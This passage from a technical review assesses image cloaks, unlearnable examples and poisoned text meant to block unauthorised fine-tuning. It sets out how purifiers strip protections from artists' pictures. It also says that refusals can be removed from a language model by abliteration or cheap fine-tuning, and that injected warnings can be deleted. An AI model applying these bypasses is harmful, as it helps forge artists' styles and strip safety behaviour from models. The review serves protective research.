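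The test covered five historical and five contemporary artists. For each artist, Stable Diffusion 2.1 was fine-tuned on 18 protected pictures and used to generate images for ten prompts. Five online workers then compared each image with one from a model trained on the same artist's unprotected pictures. The success rate is the share of judgements that favour the image from the model trained on protected pictures. A rate of 50 percent means the protection makes no difference, and a rate near zero means it works completely.

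The best single method reached a median above 40 percent against each of the three tools. It did about equally well on historical artists (42.2 percent) and contemporary ones (43.5 percent), although the model had probably seen little of the contemporary artists' work before. When the forger could choose the best of four methods for each image, the results beat those from unprotected art. This comparison favors the forger because it sets four attempts against one, but a real forger can also keep the best of several tries.

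Glaze did worse than its makers had reported, even when the cloaked images were not cleaned first. With a standard fine-tuning script, raters preferred 30 percent of the imitations made from cloaked pictures to those made from clean ones. Hönig and colleagues calculate that Glaze's original results imply at most 10 percent. The two groups' scripts differed mainly in software library, model and settings, which a protector cannot control. Glaze still hindered forgers who did not clean the images, since the figure would be about 50 percent if cloaking had no effect.

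Neither panel of raters is ideal. The artists in the Glaze surveys had reason to hope that the tool worked, while the online workers may have missed differences that an artist would see. Hönig and colleagues tried to recruit artists, but most were reluctant to join a study of the tools' limits. They argue that lay judgement still matters because lay people buy art. Their study also included only ten artists, and protection varied widely among them. The best-protected artists were often those whose style the model could not imitate from clean pictures either.

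*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) uses the public protection tools to defeat the protection they provide, as the adaptive trainer did with face cloaks. It trains a network on matching pictures with and without the perturbation, so that the network can recognise a perturbation and remove it. According to the University of Cambridge, where Foerster is a doctoral student, it detected Nightshade pictures with 99.98 percent accuracy. The Nightshade team had tested several general filters, none of which caught more than about half of the poisoned pictures, and had left detectors built specifically for Nightshade to later work.

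Detection can be this accurate because the perturbations are structured. Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, found that the changes made by Glaze and Nightshade follow the content of the picture in regular patterns. Applying one tool after the other makes the cloaking easier to detect.

LightShed's code is available only on request and for research, but this restriction matters less now that general-purpose image models can do a similar job. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...* (Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) tested the same unmodified models against six protection schemes. The models weakened all six, usually more than purpose-built attacks had. In one test, the researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 19 Van Gogh paintings protected by Mist, and a classifier included Van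 Gogh in its top three predictions for 1.3 percent of the resulting pictures. That figure rose to 48 percent when the paintings were first treated with an earlier specialised attack, and to 75 percent when they were treated with a general-purpose model. Larger and newer models tended to remove more of the protection, so these schemes become less effective as image models improve, even when the improvements are not aimed at defeating them.

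Pleimling and colleagues also report that LightShed fails against Mist. In a study using cat pictures, 15 raters compared images generated after training on different versions of the pictures. In more than 85 percent of comparisons, they preferred the results of training on clean pictures to the results of training on Mist-cloaked pictures that LightShed had treated. But they showed no significant preference between the results of training on clean pictures and on Mist-cloaked pictures that LightShed had not treated. LightShed may therefore have damaged the pictures rather than left Mist's protection in place, or the sample may have been too small to tell.

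Zhao and colleagues ran the broadest test, covering six protections and 2,100 editing tasks. They trained their purifier, EditorClean, on about 2,000 public pictures with ordinary random noise, none of them protected. Training took about four hours on a single graphics card. Purifying the protected pictures brought edits of them closer to edits of the originals, reducing FID, a standard measure of the gap, by roughly 50 to 70 percent.

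More important for malicious fine-tuning, purification also restored personalisation. The following figures give the share of pictures in which the classifier recognised the right artist's style after textual inversion, as Zhao and colleagues report them:

| Protection | Pictures used as found | After ordinary image compression | After EditorClean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 9% | 66% | 99.7% |
| PhotoGuard | 12% | 92% | 98% |
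| Mist | 1% | 90% | 99% |
| None | 99.7% | 100% | 99% |

Tests with DreamBooth on 19 kinds of subject gave similar results. Models trained on protected images produced the right subject 24 percent of the time with PhotoGuard and 35 percent with Mist. Purification raised both figures to 61 percent, about the level of unprotected training. The Glaze team and Hönig and colleagues both warn that classifiers judge style poorly, but a change from 1 to 99 percent is too large for classifier error to explain. The results in the compression column are also unfavorable for protectors, because websites often compress uploaded pictures, and a trainer could remove much of the protection without knowing it was there.

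Some trainers don't need to remove a cloak. Zhao and colleagues gave pictures protected against Stable Diffusion 1.5 to five current editing systems, including ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Pro, and all five edited them about as well as clean ones. This test compared examples and involved editing instead of fine-tuning. Glaze's developers, however, found protection success ratings above 90 percent when artist and imitator used different feature extractors, but they tried only three extractors. An old cloak would probably do little to hinder fine-tuning of a much newer open model, though none of these experiments measured that directly.

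The evidence is also thinner for faces than for style. Hönig and colleagues tested only art, and Zhao and colleagues took their DreamBooth subjects from a set of categories rather than from portraits of private people. Small errors matter more in a face because viewers readily notice them, and a purifier that redraws a picture might alter the features that make someone recognisable. Cloaked portraits could therefore be slightly better protected than cloaked paintings.

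### Raising the cost, and resisting purification

Shan and colleagues, who made Glaze, presented it in 2023 as partial help until law and regulation catch up, and warned that a future countermeasure might leave pictures already online unprotected. After Hönig and colleagues shared their results, the Glaze team released version 2.1, which targets the attacks in their study, which had defeated version 2.0. An update doesn't protect pictures that artists posted earlier, a usual disadvantage for the side that moves first.

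Shan and colleagues argue that Nightshade only needs to make unauthorised training expensive. A company that trains on poisoned pictures may have to return to an older version of its model, and checking billions of pictures costs money, so buying a licence becomes more attractive. Even a perfect detector would help the artist if the company used it to exclude poisoned pictures from training.

This argument makes sense for companies that can do without any particular picture. It is much weaker for a malicious fine-tuner, who wants these twenty pictures and will clean them instead of discarding them. Cleaning also takes little extra time. EditorClean needs about a minute per picture, so a set of twenty takes about twenty minutes, roughly as long as the Glaze team found that fine-tuning takes on a cheap consumer graphics card. Somebody has to build the purifier, but only once. The remaining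 obstacle is the need to know that the pictures require cleaning, which will stop some casual users but few determined ones.

AntiPure, the method of Yang and colleagues, tries to resist purification itself. The obvious approach would be to design a perturbation that passes through the purifier intact. Yang and colleagues reject it because purifiers involve chance, and their output varies far more from run to run than a protected picture differs from a clean one. AntiPure attacks the purifier instead. It looks for the δ that maximises

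‖Pure(x + δ) − (x + δ)‖,

where Pure is the purification step, so that cleaning the picture distorts it and the model then learns from the distorted version.

A purifier is harder to disrupt than a model in training. The kind that AntiPure targets has no encoder, the most fragile part of Stable Diffusion, and its weights are frozen, so poisoned data cannot change them. It also preserves the picture's broad structure and redraws mainly the fine detail, which leaves only that detail to disturb. AntiPure therefore concentrates on fine detail and tries to make the purifier misestimate how much noise remains at each step. In its developers' tests, it distorted the final output more than earlier protections did, with less visible change to the picture. They describe it as a diagnostic tool and concede that it cannot cause the gross distortions that earlier methods produce when the training images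 are not purified. Its more modest aims are to make imitation harder and the results easier to recognise as fakes.

None of these results establishes that a protection survives a trainer who responds to it. Glaze's makers assumed an imitator with full knowledge of their method, but Hönig and colleagues bypassed the protection with a small change to one of the countermeasures the makers had tried. AntiPure's design relies on a purifier with frozen weights, and a trainer could retrain one on pictures that AntiPure has altered, much as LightShed was trained on the output of public tools. In *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, a survey of protective perturbations, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) find that most teams still test mainly against opponents who adapt weakly or not at all.

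Pleimling and colleagues let the protector adapt by building their own removal model into the calculation of two protections, so that each new perturbation accounted for the expected cleaning. UnGANable guards faces against manipulation by an older type of generator. Of 17 pictures on which removal had worked before, 83 percent lost their protection again. SIREN marks pictures so that their owner can later prove that someone fine-tuned a model on them. Removal still cut the rate of successful tracing from 99 percent to zero. In both cases the protector knew exactly which removal model the attacker would use, and the attacker did not have to change anything.

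Pleimling and colleagues see more promise in perturbations that alter a picture's broad, gradual variations, because a removal tool has to preserve those to keep the picture usable. VINE, a watermark that already works this way, withstood their image models better than other schemes did, but a much simpler alteration that most viewers would not notice destroyed it.

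## Laboratory tests of unlearnable examples

Glaze and Nightshade are meant to teach a generator the wrong style or subject. Unlearnable examples are more radical, since they are meant to keep a model trained on them from learning anything useful. Researchers have tested them mostly on classifiers, networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes.

The usual test uses CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes such as cats, dogs and frogs. The protector alters the training pictures, typically changing each colour value by at most 8 on a 0-to-255 scale, and leaves the labels correct. The trainer then trains a network on them, and the researchers measure its accuracy on unaltered pictures it has not seen. Training on clean pictures gives about 95 percent accuracy and guessing gives 10 percent, so the protector wants a result near 10 percent.

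### Lowering the loss to zero

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, introduced error-minimising noise. AdvDM and similar tools raise the model's loss on a picture, whereas this method lowers it as far as possible:

min over θ of [ min over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], averaged over the training pictures

Here f_θ is the surrogate model with weights θ, and y is the picture's correct label. The usual loss for a classifier is L = −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Meerza, Ozturk and colleagues (2026), in *DiffUE*, describe the calculation as a loop:

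1. The outer minimisation trains the surrogate for a few steps on the pictures as currently perturbed.
2. The inner minimisation holds the weights fixed and adjusts the perturbations, within the size limit, to lower the loss further.
3. The two steps alternate until the surrogate labels almost every perturbed picture correctly.

The perturbation prevents learning because the size of a weight update depends on how wrong the model is. With the loss −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct class, the gradient on that class's score has size 1 − p. A model that guesses evenly among ten classes has p = 0.1, so the gradient is 0.9. If the perturbation raises p to 0.999, the gradient falls to 0.001, which is 900 times smaller. The weights then hardly change, and the model learns almost nothing about the rest of the picture.

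The protector can compute the noise per sample, with a separate perturbation for each picture, or per class, with one pattern for all the cats and another for all the dogs. A class pattern is easy to add to new pictures, but a trainer who averages many pictures of cats may be able to make it out. Huang and colleagues found that both forms work. Later papers that report CIFAR-10 results for error-minimising noise give accuracies from 12 percent, in the tests by Meerza and colleagues, to 27 percent, in those by Ye, Su and Qian (2025), in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*

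### A shortcut that disappears at test time

Suppose there are 100 training pictures, 50 of cats and 50 of dogs. The protector lightens one corner pixel in every cat picture and darkens it in every dog picture. The shape of the ears also indicates the animal, but only in 80 of the pictures.

The network starts with random weights, so it cannot detect ears. Learning to detect them would take many small updates, while learning to read one pixel takes very few. The network soon sorts all 100 pictures by the corner pixel, p approaches 1, and the updates shrink before an ear detector can form. The corners of the test pictures are unaltered, so the network cannot sort them by that pixel and gets about half of them right. If it had trained on unaltered pictures, it would have learned to use the ears and scored 80 percent.

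Real perturbations usually cover the whole picture, but they work in much the same way. Ye and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis of several unlearnable datasets, in which a weighted sum of a perturbation's pixel values identified the class almost perfectly. Protectors can therefore build shortcuts by hand, without a surrogate. One-Pixel Shortcut changes a single pixel per picture, and LSP adds synthetic patterns that are easy to tell apart. In tests by Ye and colleagues, One-Pixel Shortcut cut accuracy to 12 percent and LSP cut it to 10 percent, both protecting the pictures better than error-minimising noise did.

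### Teaching the wrong class

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, did the opposite of Huang and colleagues and maximised the error. They first trained a surrogate on clean pictures, then kept its weights θ* fixed and searched for

max over δ of the sum of L(f_θ*(x + δ), y) over the training pictures.

A second version assigned each class y a wrong class g(y) and minimised L(f_θ*(x + δ), g(y)). For example, this might push every dog picture toward "cat".

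A new network trained on the first kind of poison reached 6 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 20 percent for error-minimising noise in the same test. Random noise of the same size left accuracy at 91 percent. On ImageNet, which has over a million pictures in 1,000 classes, the wrong-class version reduced accuracy from 67 to 1.5 percent.

A score below the 10 percent expected from guessing means the network learned something. The perturbed dog pictures contain faint features that networks associate with cats, but their label is still "dog". The new network learns to connect those features with "dog", and then classifies real cats as dogs. To check this explanation, Fowl and colleagues relabelled each perturbed picture with the class that the surrogate assigned to it. Accuracy on ordinary pictures rose from 6 to 76 percent, so the perturbed pictures contained plenty of useful information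 under the wrong labels.

The networks in these tests labelled 99.99 percent of their perturbed training pictures correctly, but only 6 percent of the clean originals. A trainer who checked the model only on perturbed pictures could think that training had worked, but anyone who tested it on a few clean pictures would quickly find the problem.

### Blurring, greyscale and adversarial training

Error-minimising noise is fragile. Meerza and colleagues tried several countermeasures against it and against their own method, DiffUE. The figures are accuracies on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures:

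| Trainer's countermeasure | Error-minimising noise | DiffUE | Clean training pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 11% | 96% |
| Gaussian blur | 33% | 12% | 91% |
| Conversion to greyscale | 83% | 14% | 92% |
| Adversarial training | 77% | 17% | 87% |
| UEraser, which alters pictures during training to raise the loss | 90% | 14% | 93% |
| LUE, purification with a diffusion model | 90% | 34% | 91% |

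Converting the pictures to greyscale takes one line of code and restores most of the lost accuracy. JPEG compression raised accuracy from 12 to 45 percent.

Error-maximising poison holds up better against simple processing. In tests by Fowl and colleagues, blurring the pictures left accuracy at 12 percent, and blending pairs of pictures left it at 16 percent. Adversarial training raised accuracy to 83 percent, but it is slow and makes the model worse at ordinary pictures. On ImageNet, it lowers the accuracy of one standard network from 76 to 48 percent even when the data is clean. These drawbacks may deter a company training a large classifier, but they matter less to someone who needs only a passable model for one purpose.

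DiffUE resists these measures because it perturbs a summary of the picture's general content instead of adding noise directly to the pixels. An autoencoder summarises the content in 512 numbers, and DiffUE changes those numbers and generates the picture again. The result differs from the original in, for example, its lighting or tone, which blurring and compression preserve. Pleimling and colleagues considered this kind of broad variation more promising for cloaks. In a survey, 56 photographers, artists and other people who post pictures judged 98.5 percent of the DiffUE pictures acceptable, the same share as for the originals. However, the countermeasures in the table were designed against pixel noise. The tests did not include a trainer who runs DiffUE on other pictures and trains a network to undo its changes, as LightShed does for Glaze and Nightshade.

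### Clean pictures in the mix

Even a perfect perturbation does little damage if the trainer also has clean data. Fowl and colleagues trained a network on a clean tenth of CIFAR-10, and it reached 82 percent accuracy. When they added the other nine tenths in poisoned form, it reached 85 percent. With half the pictures clean, the network scored about 92 percent whether or not they added the poisoned half. The poisoned pictures were nearly worthless for training, but they did not undo what the network learned from the clean ones. However, *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports a considerable drop in accuracy for a newer method.

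The low accuracies in this field therefore depend on an unusual situation, in which one party alters the whole training set and the trainer uses it unchanged. Fowl and colleagues imagine a social media company that perturbs its users' pictures before publishing them. The experiments are good evidence for that case, since several teams have produced the effect with different networks and datasets. Malicious fine-tuners, however, choose their own data. None of these experiments gives the trainer that choice, so they can't show how often the poison would reach a malicious fine-tuner or stop one who keeps trying.

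The protector doesn't always have to alter the whole dataset. Meerza and colleagues perturbed only the frog images in CIFAR-10, and the trained network mistook ordinary frogs for horses, dogs and cats but still recognised the other classes. In a face recognition test, Fowl and colleagues perturbed only the photos of the people they wanted to protect. Accuracy on those people fell from 86 percent to 8 percent with error-maximising poison and to 16 percent with error-minimising noise. One person's pictures can therefore be unlearnable even when everyone else's are clean, provided the trainer has no clean pictures of that person.

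### Why pretraining undoes the protection

Most tests of unlearnable examples start from a network with random weights. Two teams found in 2026 that starting from a pretrained model, as fine-tuners do, removes much of the protection.

The cats and dogs example shows why. Suppose the network already has an ear detector from pretraining and only has to learn how much weight to give the ears and the corner pixel. Each feature counts as +1 if it points to a cat and −1 if it points to a dog, and the network adds the two weighted values. Both weights start at zero, so p is 0.5 for every picture. The corner is right in all 100 pictures, so the first update raises its weight by 0.5 × 100 = 50 units. The ears are right in 80 pictures and wrong in 20, so their weight rises by 0.5 × (80 − 20) = 30 units. The corner still gets more weight, but the ears get some before the loss vanishes. In the test pictures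 the corner is neutral, so the prediction depends only on the ears and the network scores 80 percent.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, measured the effect on ResNet-18, a standard image network. They pretrained it on ImageNet and then fine-tuned all its weights on protected CIFAR-10 pictures. The table compares the results with training from random weights:

| Protection | Accuracy from random weights | Accuracy from pretrained weights |
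|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise | 16% | 62% |
| TUE, designed to work across training methods | 11% | 83% |
| REM, designed to resist adversarial training | 15% | 74% |
| LSP, a hand-built shortcut | 14% | 54% |
| GUE, which uses a trained noise generator | 13% | 23% |
| BAIT, the team's own method | 10% | 14% |

Fine-tuning on clean pictures gave 84 percent accuracy, so TUE offered almost no protection. GUE protected the data better on the smaller network, but accuracy rose to 71 percent with ResNet-50, a larger network of the same family. To confirm that pretraining was responsible, Li and colleagues replaced the pretrained layers one after another with random ones. Accuracy fell each time, so the protection gradually came back.

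The exact figures call for some caution because the 84 percent for clean pictures is about ten points below what the same network reached from random weights in the tests by Fowl and colleagues. This gap suggests that the fine-tuning settings were not very good. But the second team used different settings, reached 90 to 95 percent on clean pictures, and also saw the protection fail.

*Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested fine-tuning that keeps some layers frozen, a common way to save computing. With the first two of ResNet-18's four blocks of layers frozen, error-minimising noise allowed 65 percent accuracy, up from 18 percent in training from random weights. For another noise type, AR, accuracy rose from 14 to 79 percent. Freezing the last two blocks instead left accuracy with AR at 12 percent, so AR's protection depends on training changing the early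 layers.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to the early layers of a network pretrained on photographs, which react mainly to broad shapes and smooth changes, while most of the perturbation is finer detail. The frozen layers' outputs for clean and perturbed pictures had a cosine similarity above 0.98, where 1 means they point in the same direction, so very little of the noise reached the layers that were still learning. When the team pretrained networks with extra pressure on the early layers to pick out what a picture shows, accuracy on pictures with error-minimising noise rose as high as 81 percent.

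These explanations are compatible. A pretrained model has useful features from the start, and its early layers block part of the noise. Freezing layers weakens the protection, but it can also fail when every layer is trained, as Li and colleagues found. Neither team tested LoRA, which lies somewhere between the two set-ups because it freezes the original weights but trains added ones. They also did not test the error-maximising poison of Fowl and colleagues, the strongest of the early methods, so it is unclear whether that poison would still work on a pretrained model.

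### BAIT, a proposed repair

Computing the noise on a pretrained surrogate is not enough to fix this. When Li and colleagues did so with error-minimising noise, accuracy fell only from 62 to 60 percent. Wang and colleagues got accuracy down to 28 percent when the trainer used exactly the same pretrained weights as the protector, but it was 45 percent or more with other weights. If most fine-tuners use one popular open-weight model, a protector could guess the right weights, but the noise would lose much of its effect once they moved to another model.

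BAIT, short for "Binding Artificial perturbations to Incorrect Targets", tries to make the noise stronger than the picture's real content. It uses one pattern per class. If x_i is a picture of class i, y_i its label and δ_i the pattern for its class, the method looks for

min over δ of L(f_θ*(x_i + δ_j), y_j), where j is a different class from i,

and θ* are the weights that minimise L(f_θ(x_i + δ_i), y_i).

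The second line simulates the trainer, who fine-tunes a pretrained model on pictures with their own class's pattern and the correct label. The first line then puts the wrong pattern on each picture. If a picture of a dog carries the cat pattern, the surrogate should classify it as a cat. If it does, the pattern overrides what the picture shows. The protector publishes only pictures with the matching pattern, such as cats with the cat pattern and the label "cat", and a model trained on them should come to rely on the pattern.

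Finding θ* exactly would take a full fine-tuning run for every small change to the patterns, so BAIT approximates it with a single training step. It also makes the task harder in stages. The wrong class is first the one the model most easily confuses with the right one, then a random one, and finally the least similar one. The first stage alone gave 24 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, and all three gave 14 percent.

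In Li and colleagues' tests of BAIT, four pretrained networks had between 14 and 22 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the patterns were computed on the same network the trainer used. Patterns computed on one network also worked on others, though vision transformers, a newer design, resisted them better. JPEG compression had little effect until it was strong enough to visibly damage the pictures.

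Protection was weaker on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the four networks still reached 21 to 28 percent accuracy, far above the 1 percent expected from guessing. On pictures of flowers, accuracy was 25 percent. Li and colleagues did not test BAIT against adversarial training or a diffusion purifier, which had weakened earlier methods the most. Because every picture in a class carries the same pattern, a trainer who knows about BAIT might also be able to estimate the patterns by averaging pictures.

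Clean data also remains a problem. When a tenth of the training pictures were clean, accuracy under BAIT rose from 14 to 72 percent. Training on the clean tenth alone gave 68 percent, so most of the network's ability came from those pictures. BAIT kept the network from learning much from the protected pictures, as intended, but the trainer still got a working classifier.

Wang and colleagues propose a different fix, called SSC, which keeps the perturbation close to the patterns that early layers normally let through. On an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 with its first layers frozen, SSC held CIFAR-10 accuracy to 33 percent, compared with 47 to 67 percent for earlier methods. This is an improvement, but the model still learned a good deal from the protected data.

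### Other uses of the same pictures

A protector also has to guess what the trainer will use the pictures for. Ye and colleagues tested this with Taskonomy, a dataset of scenes annotated for several tasks. They trained one network to name the type of scene, find distinctive points, estimate distances and divide the picture into regions. Error-minimising noise and hand-built shortcuts hardly affected its performance on any of the four tasks.

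One likely reason is that a pattern tied to a class label doesn't help a network estimate how far away a wall is, so it still has to learn from the image itself. The change of task can't be the whole explanation, though, because the noise also failed to prevent scene classification, the kind of task it was made for. Ye and colleagues suggest that the demands of different tasks conflict when one network learns them all, which makes it hard for any perturbation to work against all of them.

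Li and colleagues applied BAIT noise computed for CIFAR-10 classification to segmentation, a task in which the network outlines objects, and found a partial effect. The score for how well the outlines match fell from 81 to 40 for aeroplanes and from 84 to 60 for birds, but rose from 36 to 49 for bicycles. UnSeg, a method designed for segmentation, lowered all five scores in the comparison, usually by more than BAIT did.

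Contrastive learning, which needs no labels, trains a network to recognise when two altered pictures come from the same original. *Transferable Unlearnable Examples* (2023) reports that this method extracts useful features from pictures protected by error-minimising noise and reaches high accuracy using those features.

A perturbation that keeps a classifier from learning a face may do nothing to stop an image generator from learning it during malicious fine-tuning, because generators don't learn to sort pictures into classes. Language models learn to predict the next word, which is even further from image classification.

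## Laboratory tests of poisoned text for language models

Researchers have also tried to make text unlearnable. Their tests mostly use harmless material such as film reviews and trivia questions, and the protector is usually a data owner who objects to unauthorised training. The results are still relevant to malicious fine-tuning because they indicate how altered text can affect a language model that has already been trained on a large amount of text.

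### Why words are harder to perturb than pixels

Words, unlike the colour values in an image, can't be changed by a small amount. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so a protector can compute how to shift those numbers to mislead the model. But the shifted numbers almost never match a real token, and the protector has to publish real words.

The usual workaround is to estimate the effect of each available token. If e_w is the embedding of the current token, e_v that of a candidate, and g the gradient of the protector's loss with respect to e_w, then swapping in the candidate changes the loss by roughly

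(e_v − e_w) · g

*To See is Not to Learn* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses this estimate to shortlist candidates and then runs the model on each one. The second step is necessary because a new word can change how the software splits the neighbouring text into tokens, which makes the estimate unreliable.

Readers also notice changes to text. Turning "5 mg" into "6 mg" is a tiny edit, but it gives the reader a different dose. Edits that preserve the meaning do little to stop a modern language model from learning, because it recovers the meaning as easily as a person does. *Rendering Data Unlearnable by Exploiting LLM Alignment Mechanisms* (Zhang and Sun, 2026) tested two older methods that make small edits of this kind, BAE and Seq2Sick. A Llama model fine-tuned on clean questions from HotpotQA, a general-knowledge question set, answered 63.4 percent of test questions correctly. It still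 scored 62.0 percent when BAE had altered the training questions and 61.4 percent when Seq2Sick had.

Two newer methods leave the original words alone and insert extra ones.

### RegText, a shortcut made of words

RegText, presented in *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection* (Java, Shahid and Agarwal, 2025), adapts the shortcut idea to labelled text, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. It searches for words that occur almost only in one class but have nothing to do with its meaning. In the paper's example, reviews of Christopher Nolan's films tend to be positive, so a model may learn to treat the name Nolan as praise.

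RegText scores each word w for each class y:

score(w, y) = log₂ [ p(w, y)^k / (p(w) · p(y)) ] − λ · log₂(1 + F_w)

The first term measures association by comparing how often the word and the class occur together with how often they would if unrelated. The exponent k keeps words that occur only once from dominating. The second term is a penalty that grows with F_w, the number of times the word appears in the dataset. It is meant to remove common words that do carry the meaning, such as "good".

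Java and colleagues set k to 3 and λ to 2, and with these values the formula simplifies. If s is the share of a word's occurrences that fall in class y, the score equals

3 · log₂(s) + 2 · log₂(F_w / (1 + F_w))

plus a constant that is the same for every word in the class. Leaving out the constant, some invented counts for positive film reviews give these scores:

| Word | Occurrences | Share in positive reviews | Score |
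|---|---|---|---|
| nolan | 40 | 95% | −0.29 |
| good | 10,000 | 70% | −1.54 |
| A name that occurs once | 1 | 100% | −2.00 |
| movie | 30,000 | 50% | −3.00 |

With these settings, the ranking depends almost entirely on how exclusive a word is to one class. Rare words rank high mainly because they are more likely to be exclusive, but the second term lowers the rank of words that occur only once or twice.

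The insertion step is simple:

1. RegText removes punctuation and very common words such as "the", then ranks the rest for each class.
2. It keeps the top word for each class, or the top ten in the most varied dataset.
3. It skips texts of ten words or fewer. In every other text it picks random positions and inserts words from the list for that text's class.

The label and the original words stay the same. In one sports item from AG News, a set of news stories in four categories, a line becomes "has launched a stinging attack piston on Silverstone", and "piston" appears again later. An item about Chechen rebels gets "karzai" twice. Each class in AG News gets only one inserted word, so "piston" works like the light corner pixel in the earlier example with cats and dogs. It identifies the sports stories in the training data but is missing from the test stories.

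Java and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model than the GPT-4o named in their abstract, and two versions of Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters. In the accuracy results below, "Polarity" is a mixture of tasks, such as judging sentiment and detecting insults, in which the test tasks differ from the training tasks.

| Dataset | Model | Before fine-tuning | Clean data | RegText data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
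| Film reviews | Llama, base | 73% | 97% | 82% |
| Film reviews | Llama, instruction-tuned | 88% | 97% | 87% |
| Film reviews | GPT-4o-mini | 92% | 98% | 87% |
| AG News | Llama, base | 34% | 91% | 38% |
| AG News | Llama, instruction-tuned | 39% | 80% | 44% |
| AG News | GPT-4o-mini | 78% | 98% | 84% |
| Polarity | Llama, instruction-tuned | 59% | 66% | 51% |
| Polarity | GPT-4o-mini | 64% | 72% | 68% |

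RegText removed most of the benefit of fine-tuning in most of these cases. The clearest example is the base Llama model on AG News, which gained 4 points instead of 57. Models that already did the task well mostly kept doing so, and a trainer who is unhappy with the result can go back to the original model. RegText would still suit a protector whose only aim is to stop the model from acquiring a new ability.

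Adding any stray words to the text produces some of the effect. On the Polarity tasks, clean data raised the base Llama model's score by 31 points, data with random words in the same positions raised it by 20, and RegText data raised it by 13. The comparison with an earlier method, which adapts error-minimising noise to text, is less informative. That method is slow, so Java and colleagues applied it to only 3,200 of the 96,000 news stories and left the others clean, which meant it was very unlikely to do much damage.

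The countermeasures tested were also mild. Replacing random words with synonyms and adding spelling mistakes raised the base model's gain on Polarity to 19 points, compared with 29 for clean data treated the same way. Giving the fine-tuned model worked examples in the prompt, or asking it to reason step by step, did not help. None of these measures targets the inserted words, which are easy to find. After poisoning, "piston" occurs in nearly every sports story and almost nowhere else, so a trainer who runs the published formula on the published data would probably find it ranked first. Asking a language model to delete words that don't belong would be even simpler. An automatic checker put the rate of new grammatical errors in the news stories at only 1.6 percent, but anyone who reads "attack piston on Silverstone" will notice the error.

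RegText also depends on labels. It works because the model can predict the label "sports" from a single word, so the loss falls close to zero and learning stops. A manual of dangerous procedures has no such label. The model has to predict each word from those before it, and a stray "piston" doesn't help it predict what temperature comes next. The loss on the actual instructions would stay high, and the model would keep learning them.

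### Warnings placed before ordinary text

Zhang and Sun propose Disclaimer Injection, which doesn't need a fixed set of labels. It is meant to exploit alignment training, which teaches chat models to refuse dangerous requests. The protector asks a language model to write a pool of stern warnings, each 50 to 100 characters long, and puts a random one before each training question. In one example, a warning that a product may cause serious injury comes before the question of what happens if you rub an old lamp, and the answer is left unchanged. The version posted in January 2026 had a more alarming example, a sentence announcing ways to make acid rain.

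They fine-tuned an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters on four question sets, using LoRA, and tested it on questions without warnings. GPT-5.1 judged whether each answer agreed with the reference. The last column gives the drop as a share of the clean score:

| Question set | Clean training data | With warnings | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.4% | 38.4% | 39% |
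| TruthfulQA | 61.0% | 41.5% | 32% |
| FreshQA | 39.7% | 4.0% | 90% |
| SimpleQuestions | 55.3% | 26.5% | 52% |

The paper's text reports a 65 percent drop on HotpotQA, which comes from dividing by the lower score instead of the higher one. The corrected drops are still far larger than those from BAE and Seq2Sick. Zhang and Sun found similar losses when they trained all the model's weights instead of using LoRA, and when they used other models, including one with 70 billion parameters.

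They think this happens because the warnings make the model process ordinary questions as if they were dangerous. They first showed that a small classifier could use the model's internal activity to tell dangerous inputs from ordinary ones with more than 90 percent accuracy. They then skipped one layer of the model at a time and measured how much the output changed. Some layers that hardly mattered after clean fine-tuning became important after training on questions with warnings. When they copied those layers into the cleanly tuned model, it also began to fail at the task, while its answers to unrelated questions stayed largely the same.

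The transplant is good evidence that the damage is in those layers, but weaker evidence that alignment causes it. A warning about a product is a mild trigger, and chat models routinely answer questions with such warnings. BAE and Seq2Sick are not a good comparison because they don't add a sentence. A fairer control would put a neutral sentence of the same length, perhaps about the weather, before each question. If that did equal damage, the cause would be the difference between training and test questions, not the warning's alarming content.

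Another of Zhang and Sun's tests complicates the explanation. They trained a base Llama model, with no alignment training, on the altered text and aligned it afterwards. The model's accuracy on TruthfulQA was 29.1 percent, compared with 56.5 percent when the text was clean. They take this as a sign that the method doesn't need existing safety behaviour. But they write in their limitations that models with weak alignment, or with none by design, may not respond to the warnings. The two statements are compatible only if the later alignment activates the effect. The experiment included no model that stayed unaligned, so it can't show whether it does.

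To test an adaptive trainer, Zhang and Sun had a language model paraphrase every training example, and the results changed by less than 3 percent. However, they told the model to preserve the meaning, so it presumably only reworded the warning. A trainer who knows about the method would delete the first sentence. The warnings are unrelated to the questions, and a language model could remove them from a whole dataset in one pass.

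### Would warnings protect dangerous text?

None of these studies tested warnings placed in front of dangerous material, but the method would probably do little there. A dataset for removing refusals consists of dangerous requests with compliant answers. Those requests already trigger the alignment response, surely more strongly than a sentence about product injuries does. If that response kept a model from learning, fine-tuning on such datasets would fail. Yet it works very well, as in the case where ten examples removed a commercial model's safety behaviour.

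One difference between the two situations probably explains this. Zhang and Sun train with warnings and test without them, so whatever the model learns in its "dangerous" mode doesn't carry over to ordinary questions. A malicious fine-tuner trains on dangerous requests and then makes more of them, so the alignment response is present both times and nothing has to carry over.

A fine-tuner could also remove the model's refusals, by abliteration or a few dollars of training, before training it on technical material. The model would then be weakly aligned, and Zhang and Sun expect their method to fail on weakly aligned models.

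### Protecting pictures and text together

Many current models answer questions about pictures. Someone might fine-tune one on scanned documents or medical images paired with questions and answers. MMGuard, a method by Zhao, Tan and colleagues, alters both the picture and the question, because a model can learn from whichever is left unaltered.

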